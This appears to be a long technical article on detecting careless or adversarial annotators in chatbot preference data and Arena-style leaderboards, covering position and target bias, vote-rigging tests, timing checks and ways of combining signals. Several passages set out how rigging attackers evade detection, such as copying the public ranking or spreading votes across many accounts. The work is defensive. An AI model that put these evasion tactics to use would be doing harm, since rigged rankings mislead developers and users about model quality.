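Some annotators secretly pass their work to a chatbot, and chatbots often have position biases. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) gave three AI models 27,734 pairs of responses in random order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%. The human labels split almost exactly evenly, but this isn't evidence about human position bias, because the researchers shuffled the responses after people had judged them.

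An annotator who chose one side 61.2% of the time would be three standard deviations from an even split after about 180 judgments. At 53.1%, reaching that threshold would take about 2,300 judgments, more than many annotators make. Leans also vary too much to identify a particular model. In *PerSo* (2026), which tests how well models understand persuasion, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three clearly favoured the second. In Żatuchin's data, two runs of GPT-3.5 on the same comparison on the same day chose the first option 11% and 49% of the time.

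A simple program can also avoid any lean by clicking at random or alternating between the sides. Alternation is easy to find if the records preserve the order of the judgments. Over 100 shuffled pairs, an honest annotator should switch sides about 50 times, give or take 5, while an alternating program switches 99 times. Random clicking produces no pattern in the positions, so an investigator has to find it through agreement.

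### Why a targeted attacker can look balanced

An adversary usually cares about what a response contains or which model wrote it, and random placement puts that response on each side equally often. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes an attack in which someone works out which model wrote each response and consistently votes for or against a particular model. This attacker could vote for the same model a thousand times and still choose left about 500 times. Someone who reverses every judgment would also choose each side about equally often, so an even split is not evidence that an annotator is honest.

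A lazy attacker might still show a lean. Suppose someone clicks left without reading on 190 of 200 pairs and votes for a favoured model on the other 10. They would choose left about 195 times and look like an ordinary careless annotator. Dropping the account would remove the false votes, but the investigator might never learn of the attack. The clue would be that the five or so right-hand choices were all votes for the same model.

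## What does favouring particular models, topics or kinds of answer reveal?

Compared with honest annotators, an annotator with a target bias might more often vote for one company's chatbot, pick the worse answer to questions about vaccines, or prefer responses that flatter the user. Of all the patterns in an annotator's choices, this one comes closest to showing intent, because the annotator has to notice the target and treat it differently. Someone who clicks without reading can't do that, and someone who misreads the instructions will usually make the same mistake on every topic.

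Votes that consistently favour one model also do more damage to a ranking than the same number of random votes. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) altered a public set of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes and recalculated the ranks of three models. When they made 10% of the votes random, one model rose five places, one fell five and one did not move. When they instead made 10% favour a chosen model, that model rose at least four places in all three cases.

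Still, target bias doesn't prove bad faith. A doctor may disagree with everyone else on medical questions, and many honest annotators prefer longer answers. Ordinary voters on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) also show an unplanned bias. Since March 2026, the site has turned some ordinary chats into battles between models partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), models in these battles have an advantage if they come from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies. This may be because voters like a familiar style.

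### Fifty pairs in a thousand

Suppose again that honest annotators match the majority on 75% of pairs. An attacker judges 1,000 pairs, 50 of them on a target topic, and reverses only those 50 judgements.

| Pairs | Expected matches, honest annotator | Expected matches, attacker | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 750 | 725 | 1.8 |
| The 950 on other topics | 712.5 | 712.5 | 0 |
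| The 50 on the target topic | 37.5 | 12.5 | 8.2 |

As in the earlier examples, the overall drop of 2.5 percentage points is easy to miss. But on the target topic, the probability that an honest annotator would match the majority on 12 or fewer pairs is below one in ten trillion.

The other 950 judgments contain no sign of the attack, but they add random variation that hides it. If the attacker judged 10,000 pairs and still reversed only 50, the overall gap would shrink to 0.6 standard deviations, while the gap on the target topic would stay at 8.2.

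The gap also depends on how much honest annotators agree about the topic. If they match the majority on only 55% of the topic's pairs, an annotator who reverses every judgment matches on 45%. Over 50 pairs, that is a gap of 1.4 standard deviations. A gap of eight would take about 1,600 pairs.

Agreement can be low on open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system, with unlimited time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several people, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. Zhao and colleagues warn that attackers could hide bad votes among votes on such questions.

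### Counting votes for a target

When the target is a model, the investigator doesn't have to rely on agreement. They can count how often the annotator chose the target's responses and compare that with how often honest annotators would:

$$B = \frac{\sum (x_i - p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

The sums cover only the pairs that include the target. For each pair, *x* is 1 if the annotator chose the target's response and 0 if not, and *p* is the probability that an honest annotator would choose it. *B* is roughly the number of standard deviations between how often the annotator chose the target and how often an honest annotator would be expected to. An annotator who chose the target in 45 of 50 pairs with equally strong models has a *B* of (45 − 25)/3.54, or 5.7.

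Infit uses the same residuals but squares them, which discards their direction. When *p* is 0.5, the squared residual is 0.25 whichever response the annotator chooses. Infit on these 50 pairs is therefore exactly 1, the expected value for an honest judge.

*B* can also work on open-ended questions. Honest people who disagree about individual answers should still divide their votes between evenly matched models, so someone who always votes for the same one will stand out.

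The formula works for kinds of answer too, with *x* set to 1 when the annotator picks, say, the longer response. But *p* is harder to find. Random placement makes honest choices split evenly between left and right, whereas the investigator has to use other people's choices to estimate how often honest annotators choose a particular model or the longer answer. Honest annotators' tastes also vary, so their values of *B* will spread more widely than chance alone predicts.

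Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker can also help a model by voting against its rivals. An investigator should therefore check for bias against models as well as towards them.

### Searching without knowing the target

An investigator who doesn't know the target has to test many possible targets, and some honest annotators will appear to be sabotaging one of them by chance. If each annotator judges five pairs on each of 200 topics, an honest annotator might disagree with the majority on all five pairs for about one topic in 1,024. Each honest annotator would then have an 18% chance of doing so on at least one of the 200 topics. Among 500 honest annotators, about 90 would appear to be sabotaging at least one topic.

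A stricter limit prevents these false alarms but makes attacks harder to find. Checking 500 annotators for 200 targets takes 100,000 comparisons. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the investigator can divide 5% by 100,000 and flag only results that an honest annotator would produce less than once in two million cases.

Five pairs can never provide evidence that strong. The table shows results for 50 pairs per target. Reaching that number is possible if each pair counts towards several targets, such as its topic, its two models and the length of the answers.

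| | One target chosen in advance | 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Matches out of 50 that lead to a flag | 31 or fewer | 20 or fewer |
| Chance of catching someone who reverses every target judgment | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| Chance of catching someone who reverses half of them | 97% | 10% |

The wider search still catches a blatant attacker, but it misses most people who reverse only half of their target judgments.

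Investigators can reduce this problem by listing likely targets in advance, such as the developer's own models or an upcoming election. They can also search half of the data and test only the suspicious cases on the other half. In the 1,000-pair example, each half would contain about 25 target pairs, and the attacker's expected score on them would still be 5.8 standard deviations too low.

### Chatbot Arena's test for anomalous users

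Chiang and colleagues designed a test that checks whether a Chatbot Arena user votes like earlier users, without looking for any particular target. It works like this:

1. For each vote, find all past votes on the same two models. Calculate a p-value, which is low if the vote favours the second model and few past votes did:

$$p_i = \frac{1 + \text{past votes at least as favourable to the second model}}{1 + \text{all past votes on the pair}}$$

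2. Combine the p-values of the user's first *j* votes by Fisher's method:

$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j}\ln p_i$$

3. Compare *M* with a limit at five random values of *j* between 1 and 100. Flag the user if *M* reaches the limit at any of them.

The limit comes from the chi-squared distribution with 2*j* degrees of freedom, which *M* would follow if every p-value were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An honest user could be wrongly flagged at any of the five checks, so each check uses only a fifth of the permitted error rate, *α*. The random timing stops users from planning their behaviour around the checks.

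Suppose a pair has 999 past votes, 99 of them for the second model. A new vote for the second model gets a p-value of 100/1,000, or 0.1, and adds 4.6 to *M*. A vote for the first model gets a p-value of 1, because every past vote was at least as favourable to the second model, and so adds nothing.

Each p-value therefore measures surprise in one direction only. "First" and "second" refer to positions in a fixed list of models, not to the sides of the screen, so a vote for an unpopular model counts as surprising only if that model comes later in the list than its opponent. A user might vote 100 times, always for a model that only 10% of past voters preferred. If that model comes second in half of the pairs, *M* reaches 230, and the user passes because the limit at *α* = 0.1 is 243. If the formula instead counted the rarer choice as surprising in every pair, *M* would reach 460.

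The test can also miss target bias among evenly matched models. When a model faces equally strong opponents, the chance that someone votes for it 20 times in a row is one in a million. But because no single vote is surprising, each p-value is at least 0.5 and *M* is at most 27.7, far below the limit of 60.4. The same votes would give a *B* of 4.5.

### What the trial showed

Chiang and colleagues tried the method on 25 anomalous and 25 normal users. These are the results at *α* = 0.1.

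| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 |

The test caught 13 of the 25 anomalous users (52%) and wrongly flagged one of the 25 normal users (4%). The paper reports "90% true positive", but this figure is the share of flags that were right, 13 out of 14. The true positive rate normally means the share of anomalous users caught, which was 52%.

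The share of correct flags was high partly because half of the users in the trial were anomalous. If only 1% of users were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, about 12% of flags would be correct.

The trial also didn't study sabotage, since the researchers picked the anomalous users by hand for their repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" typed 100 times. These people may have been careless, bored or testing the site. The test mostly missed users who behaved abnormally only some of the time, as a selective attacker would.

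The normal users had each cast at least 50 votes, but the site's users averaged fewer than three at the time. Someone who votes three times has only about a 14% chance of facing any of the five checks. The test also identifies users by IP address, and Zhao and colleagues note that a committed attacker can change addresses.

### A test based on likelihood

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, which appeared in January 2025, proposes a test that measures surprise in both directions. The defender uses past votes to estimate the probability that an honest user would cast each of a user's votes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood *L* of the whole record, and the test statistic is

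$$T = -2\ln L$$

A high *T* means the record is improbable. The defender then simulates many honest records of the same length and flags the user if fewer than 1% of them have a *T* at least as high.

Suppose every battle has a favourite that 90% of honest users choose. The test flags anyone who votes against the favourite in at least seven of 20 battles, because an honest user would do so only 0.2% of the time. Someone who votes at random would do so 94% of the time.

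In the paper's simulations, the attackers always voted for their target when it appeared. The test could identify them if they chose at random in other battles, but they easily avoided detection if they followed the public ranking instead. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found the same strength and weakness.

This weakness comes partly from adding up all of a user's votes, which dilutes the attack just as overall agreement does in the 1,000-pair example. If *B* were calculated only from the target model's battles, imitating honest votes in other battles wouldn't lower it. In the simulations, moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes. If honest voters choose that model in 70% of its battles, someone who always votes for it reaches a *B* of 4 after 38 votes. The attacker would need about 85 accounts to cast all 3,127 votes while keeping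 each account's *B* below 4.

The likelihood test can also flag honest people, because it compares each user with an average that may not match anyone's preferences. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models. In one population, 60% of voters rank the models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. In another, voters have ten different rankings, yet the vote totals for every pair of models are the same as in the first population.

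In the divided population, the favourite gets 60% of the votes in every pair, and members of the minority honestly vote against it every time. If the defender bases the probabilities on the pairwise totals, six such votes have a probability of 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. This is below the 1% limit, so the test would flag two in five honest users after six votes.

### Publishing slightly wrong rankings

To imitate ordinary voters, an attacker must know how they vote, and a public leaderboard provides that information. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* therefore suggests adding random noise to the scores before publishing them. Honest users vote on the answers they see, so their votes still follow the true scores, while an attacker who relies on the leaderboard follows the altered ones.

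The defender knows both sets of scores, so it can compare the two explanations directly:

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{votes} \mid \text{altered scores})}{P(\text{votes} \mid \text{true scores})}$$

A high ratio suggests that the user is following the published scores. If both sets of probabilities are right, no other test catches more attackers at the same rate of false alarms (the Neyman-Pearson lemma).

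Detection takes many votes unless the noise is large. Suppose one model beats another 70% of the time, but the altered scores make them look equal. An attacker who follows the altered scores will typically cast about 53 votes on such pairs before the ratio reaches 100. If the altered scores imply a 65% win rate instead, the attacker will cast about 800.

In the paper's simulations, adding more noise improved detection but moved models further from their true ranks, making the leaderboard less useful. Even modest noise can swap the ranks of models with close scores, and readers are often choosing between such models. The method also fails if the attacker can learn the true scores another way, such as by recalculating them from published votes.

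### What Arena does now

When *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* appeared, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. It has since added several filters.

LMArena strengthened two prompt filters in July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). One limits the number of votes kept for each of the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. The other removes conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, and affects less than 4%. These filters make some targeted voting harder, because an attacker has to recognise the target before voting for it, but neither checks the votes for directional bias.

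In September 2025, Arena began removing all votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". It says the filter removes arbitrary votes that don't reflect the quality of the responses, which suggests it targets carelessness more than sabotage. Arena's changelog doesn't explain the method, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter uses the test by Chiang and colleagues, the likelihood test or something else, or how well it would detect target bias. In January 2026, Arena reported that it was applying its vote filters more consistently, with only minimal changes to the rankings.

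In May 2026, Arena added a term to its Bradley-Terry model to correct for the average advantage models have when the earlier replies came from the same organisation's models. The term adjusts the scores for a preference shared by many voters, but it doesn't identify individual voters whose preference is unusually strong.

Arena doesn't appear to have adopted noisy rankings. Its changelog lists no such change up to late October 2026, and the company's policy favours transparency. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that its ranking code is open and that it releases some of its data, so that anyone can audit the leaderboard. That data can help outsiders find suspicious votes that Arena missed, but it can also show an attacker what ordinary votes look like.

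## What does unusual labelling speed reveal?

Labelling speed can show that an annotator did not read the responses. One very quick judgment can be enough, whereas agreement and directional bias take dozens or hundreds of judgments to measure. Speed is much weaker evidence of sabotage, because a saboteur can take as long as an honest annotator.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the time per judgment, from when the pair appears on screen to when the annotator submits a choice. This time can include breaks, which are hard to distinguish from reading in software, so an annotator's median time is more useful than the mean. If someone spends two minutes on each of 49 pairs and leaves the fiftieth open for an hour, the mean rises to 3.2 minutes but the median stays at two.

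Counting an annotator's judgments per hour can reveal rushing that the time recorded for each pair does not show. An annotator with ten pairs open at once can record three minutes on every one while completing close to 200 an hour. Hourly counts also show when an account is active for 20 hours a day, which suggests that several people share it.

A burst is a run of quick judgments in an otherwise ordinary record. If an annotator spends 150 seconds on each of 180 pairs and 5 seconds on each of the other 20, the median is still 150 seconds. The burst appears only when the investigator counts judgments in short windows, such as ten minutes. A burst may have an innocent cause, such as an annotator rushing to meet a quota, or software storing judgments during a network failure and uploading them together.

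Unnaturally regular timing suggests that a program is doing the labelling, because people's times vary even on similar pairs. If the logarithms of an honest annotator's times have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the median time is 60 seconds, about two-thirds of the times will fall between 36 and 99 seconds. For an account whose times all fall between 58 and 62 seconds, the standard deviation of the logarithms is about 0.02. But an interface that locks the submit button for the first minute could produce a similar cluster among honest people who finish reading early.

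### A floor from reading speed

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. The table shows how long a prompt and two responses take to read at these speeds.

| Total words | At 175 words a minute | At 238 | At 300 |
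|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (the rice example) | 10 s | 8 s | 6 s |
| 550 | 3 min 9 s | 2 min 19 s | 1 min 50 s |
| 2,000 | 11 min 26 s | 8 min 24 s | 6 min 40 s |

Ten seconds is an unremarkable time in which to judge the rice pair, but anyone who judged the 550-word pair that quickly can't have read it all. They would have had to read 3,300 words a minute, and Brysbaert cites a review which concluded that nobody can read faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

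A reading-speed cut-off should be well above the average, since many honest people read faster than average. At 1,000 words a minute, reading 550 words takes 33 seconds, and a shorter time is much harder to explain by fast reading.

These figures include no time for thinking or checking. The graduate students who rejudged Chatbot Arena battles spent three to five minutes on each, including time to look up facts. An annotator who spends 2 minutes 19 seconds on a 550-word pair may have read everything but probably hasn't checked much.

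Annotators don't always need to read everything, though, because one response may be in the wrong language or get the answer wrong in its first sentence. They may also have seen the prompt before. A single judgment below the reading-time floor is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The evidence is strong when a large share of an annotator's judgments fall below the floor on pairs without an obvious shortcut.

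### Why clear preferences are quick

Psychologists often describe quick choices with a drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until the balance in favour of one reaches a threshold. When one option is much better, the evidence mounts quickly. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version with two formulas:

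$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}} \qquad\quad E[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}$$

Here *r* is how much better the first option is than the second, *a* is the threshold, and *E*[*T*] is the average decision time. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 2*ar*. In the second, the average decision time falls as the gap between the options grows.

| Difference in scores | Chance of choosing the better response | Deciding time, compared with an equal pair |
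|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 39% |

A careless annotator would have a low threshold. On a pair whose scores differ by 3, halving the threshold cuts the deciding time to about a third and lowers the chance of choosing the better response from 95% to 82%. A fast choice alone therefore doesn't show whether the pair was clear or the annotator was careless.

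The recorded time also includes the time spent taking in the two options, and Sawarni and colleagues note that this may depend on the text in language tasks. With long responses, reading probably takes most of the time. Suppose an annotator reads for 139 seconds, then needs 20 seconds to decide between responses with equal scores. If the scores differ by 3 instead, deciding takes 12 seconds, but the total falls only from 159 to 151 seconds. Ordinary variation would easily hide this 5% difference.

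This might explain why 20 industrial designers in a 2025 experiment by Buckley and Zhu spent no longer on difficult pairs than on easy ones, which seems to contradict the model. They compared more than 200 school design portfolios and averaged about 50 seconds per judgment, according to RM Compare's summary, *How to enjoy fries on the beach, undisturbed by seagulls*. RM Compare has an interest in showing that its method is quick, but it also quotes the researchers' warning that the results come from one task and one sample.

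### A log-time residual

A fair comparison has to allow for the annotator's usual pace, the length of the text and the difficulty of the pair. One way is to fit a model to the logarithm of each time:

$$\ln t_{ki} = \alpha_k + \beta \ln w_i + \gamma\,|\Delta_i| + e_{ki}$$

Here *t* is the time annotator *k* spent on pair *i*, *w* is the number of words, and Δ is the estimated difference in scores. *α* is the annotator's usual pace, and *γ* should be negative if clear pairs are quicker to label. The residual *e* is what remains after these adjustments. On a logarithmic scale, half and twice the predicted time are equally unusual, and long breaks have less influence.

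Suppose the model predicts 150 seconds for a 550-word pair, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5. A judgment in 10 seconds has a residual of ln(10/150), or −2.7, which is more than five standard deviations faster than predicted. If the model predicts 15 seconds for the rice pair, the same 10 seconds gives a residual of −0.4, less than one standard deviation.

The residual can't identify someone who always rushes. An annotator who spends ten seconds on every pair gets a very low *α*, so most of their residuals are small. The investigator should therefore also compare *α* across annotators and apply the reading-time floor.

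Estimating *β* separately for each annotator provides another check. At 238 words a minute, 100 extra words add about 25 seconds. An annotator whose times don't increase with length at all probably isn't reading, even if their average time looks normal. This check would catch a program that waits for a random time before each click, but not one that waits longer for longer texts.

Residuals might occasionally help find a targeted attack. An attacker who has already decided to vote for one company's model can stop reading after recognising it. If this makes them 20% faster on 50 target pairs, their average residual there is −0.22, about three standard errors below zero. But an honest annotator with strong opinions about the topic could also be faster because they stop reading early.

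Checking the speed of individual judgments is important because people change pace. Greszki, Meyer and Schoen studied nine online surveys in *Exploring the Effects of Removing ‘Too Fast’ Responses and Respondents* (2015) and found that a respondent's speed varied considerably within a survey, so they looked for speeding on each page as well as over the whole questionnaire. Removing the answers that were too fast didn't change the overall distribution of answers. This suggests that scattered careless answers do little to distort results, but someone who concentrates false answers on one question could still change the result for that question.

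### Can response time improve training?

Most research on response time in preference learning uses it to estimate how strongly people prefer one option, rather than to detect adversarial annotators. Sawarni and colleagues found that adding response times to choices improved reward learning on synthetic data and in an image-preference task.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to combine the preferences of anonymous annotators with different tastes. If 60% of annotators slightly prefer response A and 40% strongly prefer B, counting choices favours A, even though the average preference may favour B. If strong preferences produce quick choices, response times help recover that average. The method worked on synthetic data and on a real dataset of choices between sooner and later rewards, where estimates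 from choices alone remained biased however much data there was.

Such a method could also give careless annotators more influence. In Echenique and colleagues' formula, with the threshold set to 1, a choice made at time 0.1 counts about nine times as much as one made at time 0.5. A developer would first need to remove clicks made without reading, or the method would treat them as very strong preferences.

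*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by response time, fastest first, and trains a reward model to predict larger score differences for the faster ones. It compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's judgments, because people work at different speeds. With simulated annotators and times, the method matched a standard Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% of the data, but the evidence from language-model data is less encouraging.

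They then tried MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 crowdworkers and four judgments per comparison. Agreement among the four annotators was a useful signal of preference strength, but response time was not, even when they grouped the times by annotator and text length. Using agreement instead of response time raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training.

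Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's times were uninformative because the annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it. Long reading times may have contributed too. Times could still help find annotators who don't read, because noticing that someone took ten seconds is much easier than deciding whether 140 seconds reflects a stronger preference than 150.

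### Do fast judges make worse decisions?

No More Marking's *How long does it take to assess one class’s essays* gives 20 to 30 seconds as the usual time per comparative judgment in schools, or 120 to 180 judgments an hour. In *Feedback on judges*, the company warns that a short median time may mean a judge is rushing and recommends comparing it with the judge's infit. But RM Compare reports that faster judges in its own analysis were not automatically more prone to misfit.

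However, good fit doesn't prove that fast judges read carefully. Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026), in *Beyond reliability*, had nine experienced examiners compare papers from two Norwegian law courses. On the climate law course, papers ran from about 1,000 to 3,000 words, so reading even two of the shortest would take over eight minutes. Two of that course's five examiners averaged only 18 to 24 seconds per comparison. Each examiner made 90 comparisons among 59 papers, seeing each paper about three times, so they could have made some judgments from memory. But reading every paper once would take at least four hours, while 90 comparisons at 24 seconds take 36 minutes.

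The resulting ranking still had a reliability of 0.89, and 97% of the papers came within one grade of their original marks. On the tax law course, where examiners had to justify every choice in writing, their median times ranged from about 2 to 22 minutes. Reliability there was 0.85, and 92% of papers came within one grade. These results show that fast judges can agree with one another very well, but not that working faster improves the results, since the tax papers were longer and the exams differed.

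Examiners may agree because they notice the same superficial features. Some admitted reading only parts of the papers, particularly in climate law. An expert reviewed the papers from both courses whose grades had changed by one grade between ordinary marking and the comparisons. Of the 26 that had gained a grade, 16 had a clear, accessible structure. Of the 25 that had lost a grade, 15 lacked one. Two climate law papers received an A from the comparisons after ordinary marking had given them a C and a D. Two experts reread both papers, and neither expert graded either one above a C.

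Annotators who skim chatbot answers could all reward neat formatting and miss the same factual errors. Their agreement rates would look normal, and an investigator would have reason to doubt these annotators only because they labelled faster than anyone could read the answers.

### Fatigue and changes in a rater's state

Timing records may also help detect tiredness and other changes in a rater's state. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit that uses session length, gaps between judgments and drift over time as indirect signs of that state. Its main hypothesis is that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation, especially when the prompt describes distress.

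In the paper's example of how this could affect training, 20% of labels come from raters in such a state, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. The overall share of that kind of answer then rises by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the increase. Raters who work the same shift with the same workload could also develop the same bias at the same time, which an investigator might mistake for coordination.

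Strain may change preference labels, but nobody has shown that it does, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. In Buckley and Zhu's experiment, most designers kept a steady pace over dozens of consecutive judgments, and only a few showed signs of fatigue. However, some of the law examiners described their 90 comparisons as mechanical or mentally tiring.

An investigator can look for fatigue by comparing the beginning and end of each session. A bias caused by fatigue should grow during the session and shrink after a break, while there is no obvious reason for a deliberate bias to do so. The comparison needs a lot of data. If agreement falls from 75% in the first 100 judgments to 65% in the last 100, the drop is only about 1.6 standard errors. With 500 judgments in each group, the same drop is about 3.5 standard errors. The investigator must also check that the later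 pairs weren't harder.

### Missing times and normal speeds

Many developers and outside researchers can't run these checks on existing data. Echenique and colleagues write that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet log response times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* says timestamps are often available but annotator identities less reliably so. A timestamp records when an annotator submitted a judgment, not when they started it. The time since their previous judgment gives a rough estimate of how long they took, but calculating it requires knowing which judgments came from the same person.

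When labelling times are recorded, a normal speed is very weak evidence of honesty. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* examined 62,639 survey responses. It classed respondents as bogus if they reported living outside the country, gave several irrelevant answers, took the survey more than once or approved of everything. Speeders finished in under three minutes, while the median time was seven minutes.

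Speeders made up 13% of the bogus respondents but only 1.5% of all respondents, so speeding was a useful warning sign. Passing the speed check, however, was very weak evidence that a respondent was genuine, because 87% of the bogus respondents also passed. Raising the limit to four minutes flagged 5.6% of all respondents and still missed 75% of the bogus ones.

In the crowdsourced part of the study, bogus respondents were slower than others, with a median time of 701 seconds compared with 489. Pew cites a similar finding by TurkPrime, a company that runs online studies, about workers who hid their location. TurkPrime suggested that these workers had difficulty reading English or were doing several tasks at once. The same could be true of people who buy annotation accounts.

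A deliberate attacker can also wait before clicking. At 139 seconds each, the 5,600 flips discussed earlier would take 216 hours instead of 59. The delay matters little to someone who controls many accounts, because they can wait on all of them at once.

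## How should the signals be combined into a decision about an annotator?

Each signal has innocent explanations, so an investigator should compare several before acting. No More Marking's judging software for schools lists each judge's infit, median time and percentage of left-hand choices side by side. According to No More Marking's *The quick start guide*, an infit above 1.2 with a short median time suggests carelessness. The same infit with an ordinary median time could come from a misunderstanding or a different idea of good writing.

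No More Marking's *Looking at the performance of your judges on a task* suggests contacting any judge whose infit reaches 1.3 to check that they understand the process. The school can also review the judge's individual decisions, since a few mistakes can raise infit when the judge has made few decisions. If the problem remains, the school can exclude the judge's decisions and recalculate the scores. The company normally advises against removing the judge altogether. It considers infit unreliable when AI models did most of the judging.

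The table of judges has no column for target bias. A school could calculate it, because the software exports the winner, loser, date and duration of every decision. Schools have little reason to do this, but a company training an AI model has a reason to.

### What each behaviour should look like

Suppose an annotator has judged 400 pairs, 20 of them on a target topic, and honest annotators match the majority on 75% of pairs. The numbers below are expected distances from honest work, in standard deviations. The target column compares the annotator's agreement on target pairs with their agreement on all other pairs.

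| Behaviour | Agreement | Left-hand choices | Target | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0 | 0 | 0 | Time to read |
| Random answering | −11.5 | 0 | 0 | Often too fast to read |
| Always clicking left | −11.5 | +20 | 0 | Often too fast to read |
| Reversing every judgment | −23 | 0 | 0 | Time to read |
| Reversing only on the target | −1.2 | 0 | −5.0 | Time to read |

A rule that excludes annotators only when two different signals look wrong would miss an attacker who reverses labels only on a particular target. A careless annotator often looks unusual on two or three measures, but this attacker looks unusual on only one, and only if the investigator has thought of the right target. The second piece of evidence has to come from the same signal on new data, for example from 20 more target pairs sent to the annotator.

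Different checks also catch different careless or confused annotators. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, excluded two annotators after a qualifying test. One got two of three attention checks (items that tell the annotator which answer to select) right, below the 80% pass mark. The other passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the other annotators on one question. The first exclusion rests on a single mistake, and someone who gets 95% of such checks right would still miss at least one of three about 14% of the time.

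### Why most flagged annotators can be honest

Suppose 25 of 5,000 annotators are adversaries, and a test catches 90% of adversaries while wrongly flagging 1% of honest annotators. The test flags about 22 adversaries and 50 honest annotators, so a flagged annotator is still more likely to be honest. This happens because honest annotators outnumber adversaries by 199 to 1.

A second test of the same quality multiplies the odds again:

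$$\text{odds of being an adversary} = \frac{25}{4975} \times \frac{0.90}{0.01} \times \frac{0.90}{r}$$

Here *r* is the share of honest people failing the first test who also fail the second. If the tests are independent among honest people, *r* is still 0.01 and the odds are about 41 to 1. If *r* is 0.2, the odds are only 2 to 1.

| Rule for flagging | Adversaries flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
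|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the first test | 22 | 50 | 31% |
| Fails both, independent tests | 20 | Fewer than 1 | 98% |
| Fails both, *r* = 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Fails either, independent tests | 25 | 99 | 20% |

Flagging anyone who fails either test finds nearly all the adversaries, but four-fifths of the people it flags are honest. That may be acceptable when a flag only leads to a review. The knockoff filter that Xu and colleagues used limits the share of honest people among those flagged for position bias, but that limit doesn't apply to a decision that combines several signals.

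### Why agreement and speed overlap

Agreement and speed are not independent, because the same innocent causes affect both. A tired annotator, or one with a quota to meet, may read less, work faster and make more mistakes. The pairs can also affect both, since two short answers of nearly equal quality take little time to read and honest people often disagree about them.

The overall link can be weak. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), 674 workers answered questions about videos. The time a worker spent correlated at 0.227 with recall (the share of correct labels they found) and at only 0.036 with precision (the share of their labels that were correct). If agreement and speed followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.227, about 4% of honest people who failed one test would fail the other. In the example above, about two honest people would then fail both tests.

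The real overlap could be larger, because an overall correlation is a poor guide to the extremes. Just ten honest people out of 4,975 who skim everything would produce the overlap of one-fifth. An investigator can estimate the overlap by applying both tests to annotators with a long record of good work.

Speed is also a poor second test for sabotage, because low agreement combined with very fast work fits carelessness better. That combination may justify dropping the annotator's labels, but not accusing the annotator of an attack.

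### Questions with known answers

A golden question is a pair whose answer the developer knows, mixed in with the ordinary pairs. It is a better second test for an annotator with low agreement, because an honest annotator with unusual tastes should still get it right.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied how many checks a developer needs to assess one annotator. In their model, the annotator reads a share *h* of the pairs and guesses on the rest. The chance that a label matches the check is

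$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + c\,h}{2}$$

where *c* measures how clear the check is. If every careful reader gives the same answer, *c* is 1. If the annotator and an expert would each choose the better response 75% of the time, *c* is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.25.

The next table uses this formula to compare a careful annotator with one who guesses on 20% of pairs. The last column gives the approximate number of checks that keeps both kinds of error at or below 5%.

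| Check | Careful annotator matches | Annotator who guesses on 20% matches | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's label, where people split 75 to 25 | 62.5% | 60% | 4,100 |
| An expert's label, where people split 95 to 5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 |
| The annotator's own earlier label, if careful people repeat 95% | 95% | 86% | 110 |
| The annotator's own earlier label, if careful people repeat 68% | 68% | 64.4% | 1,900 |
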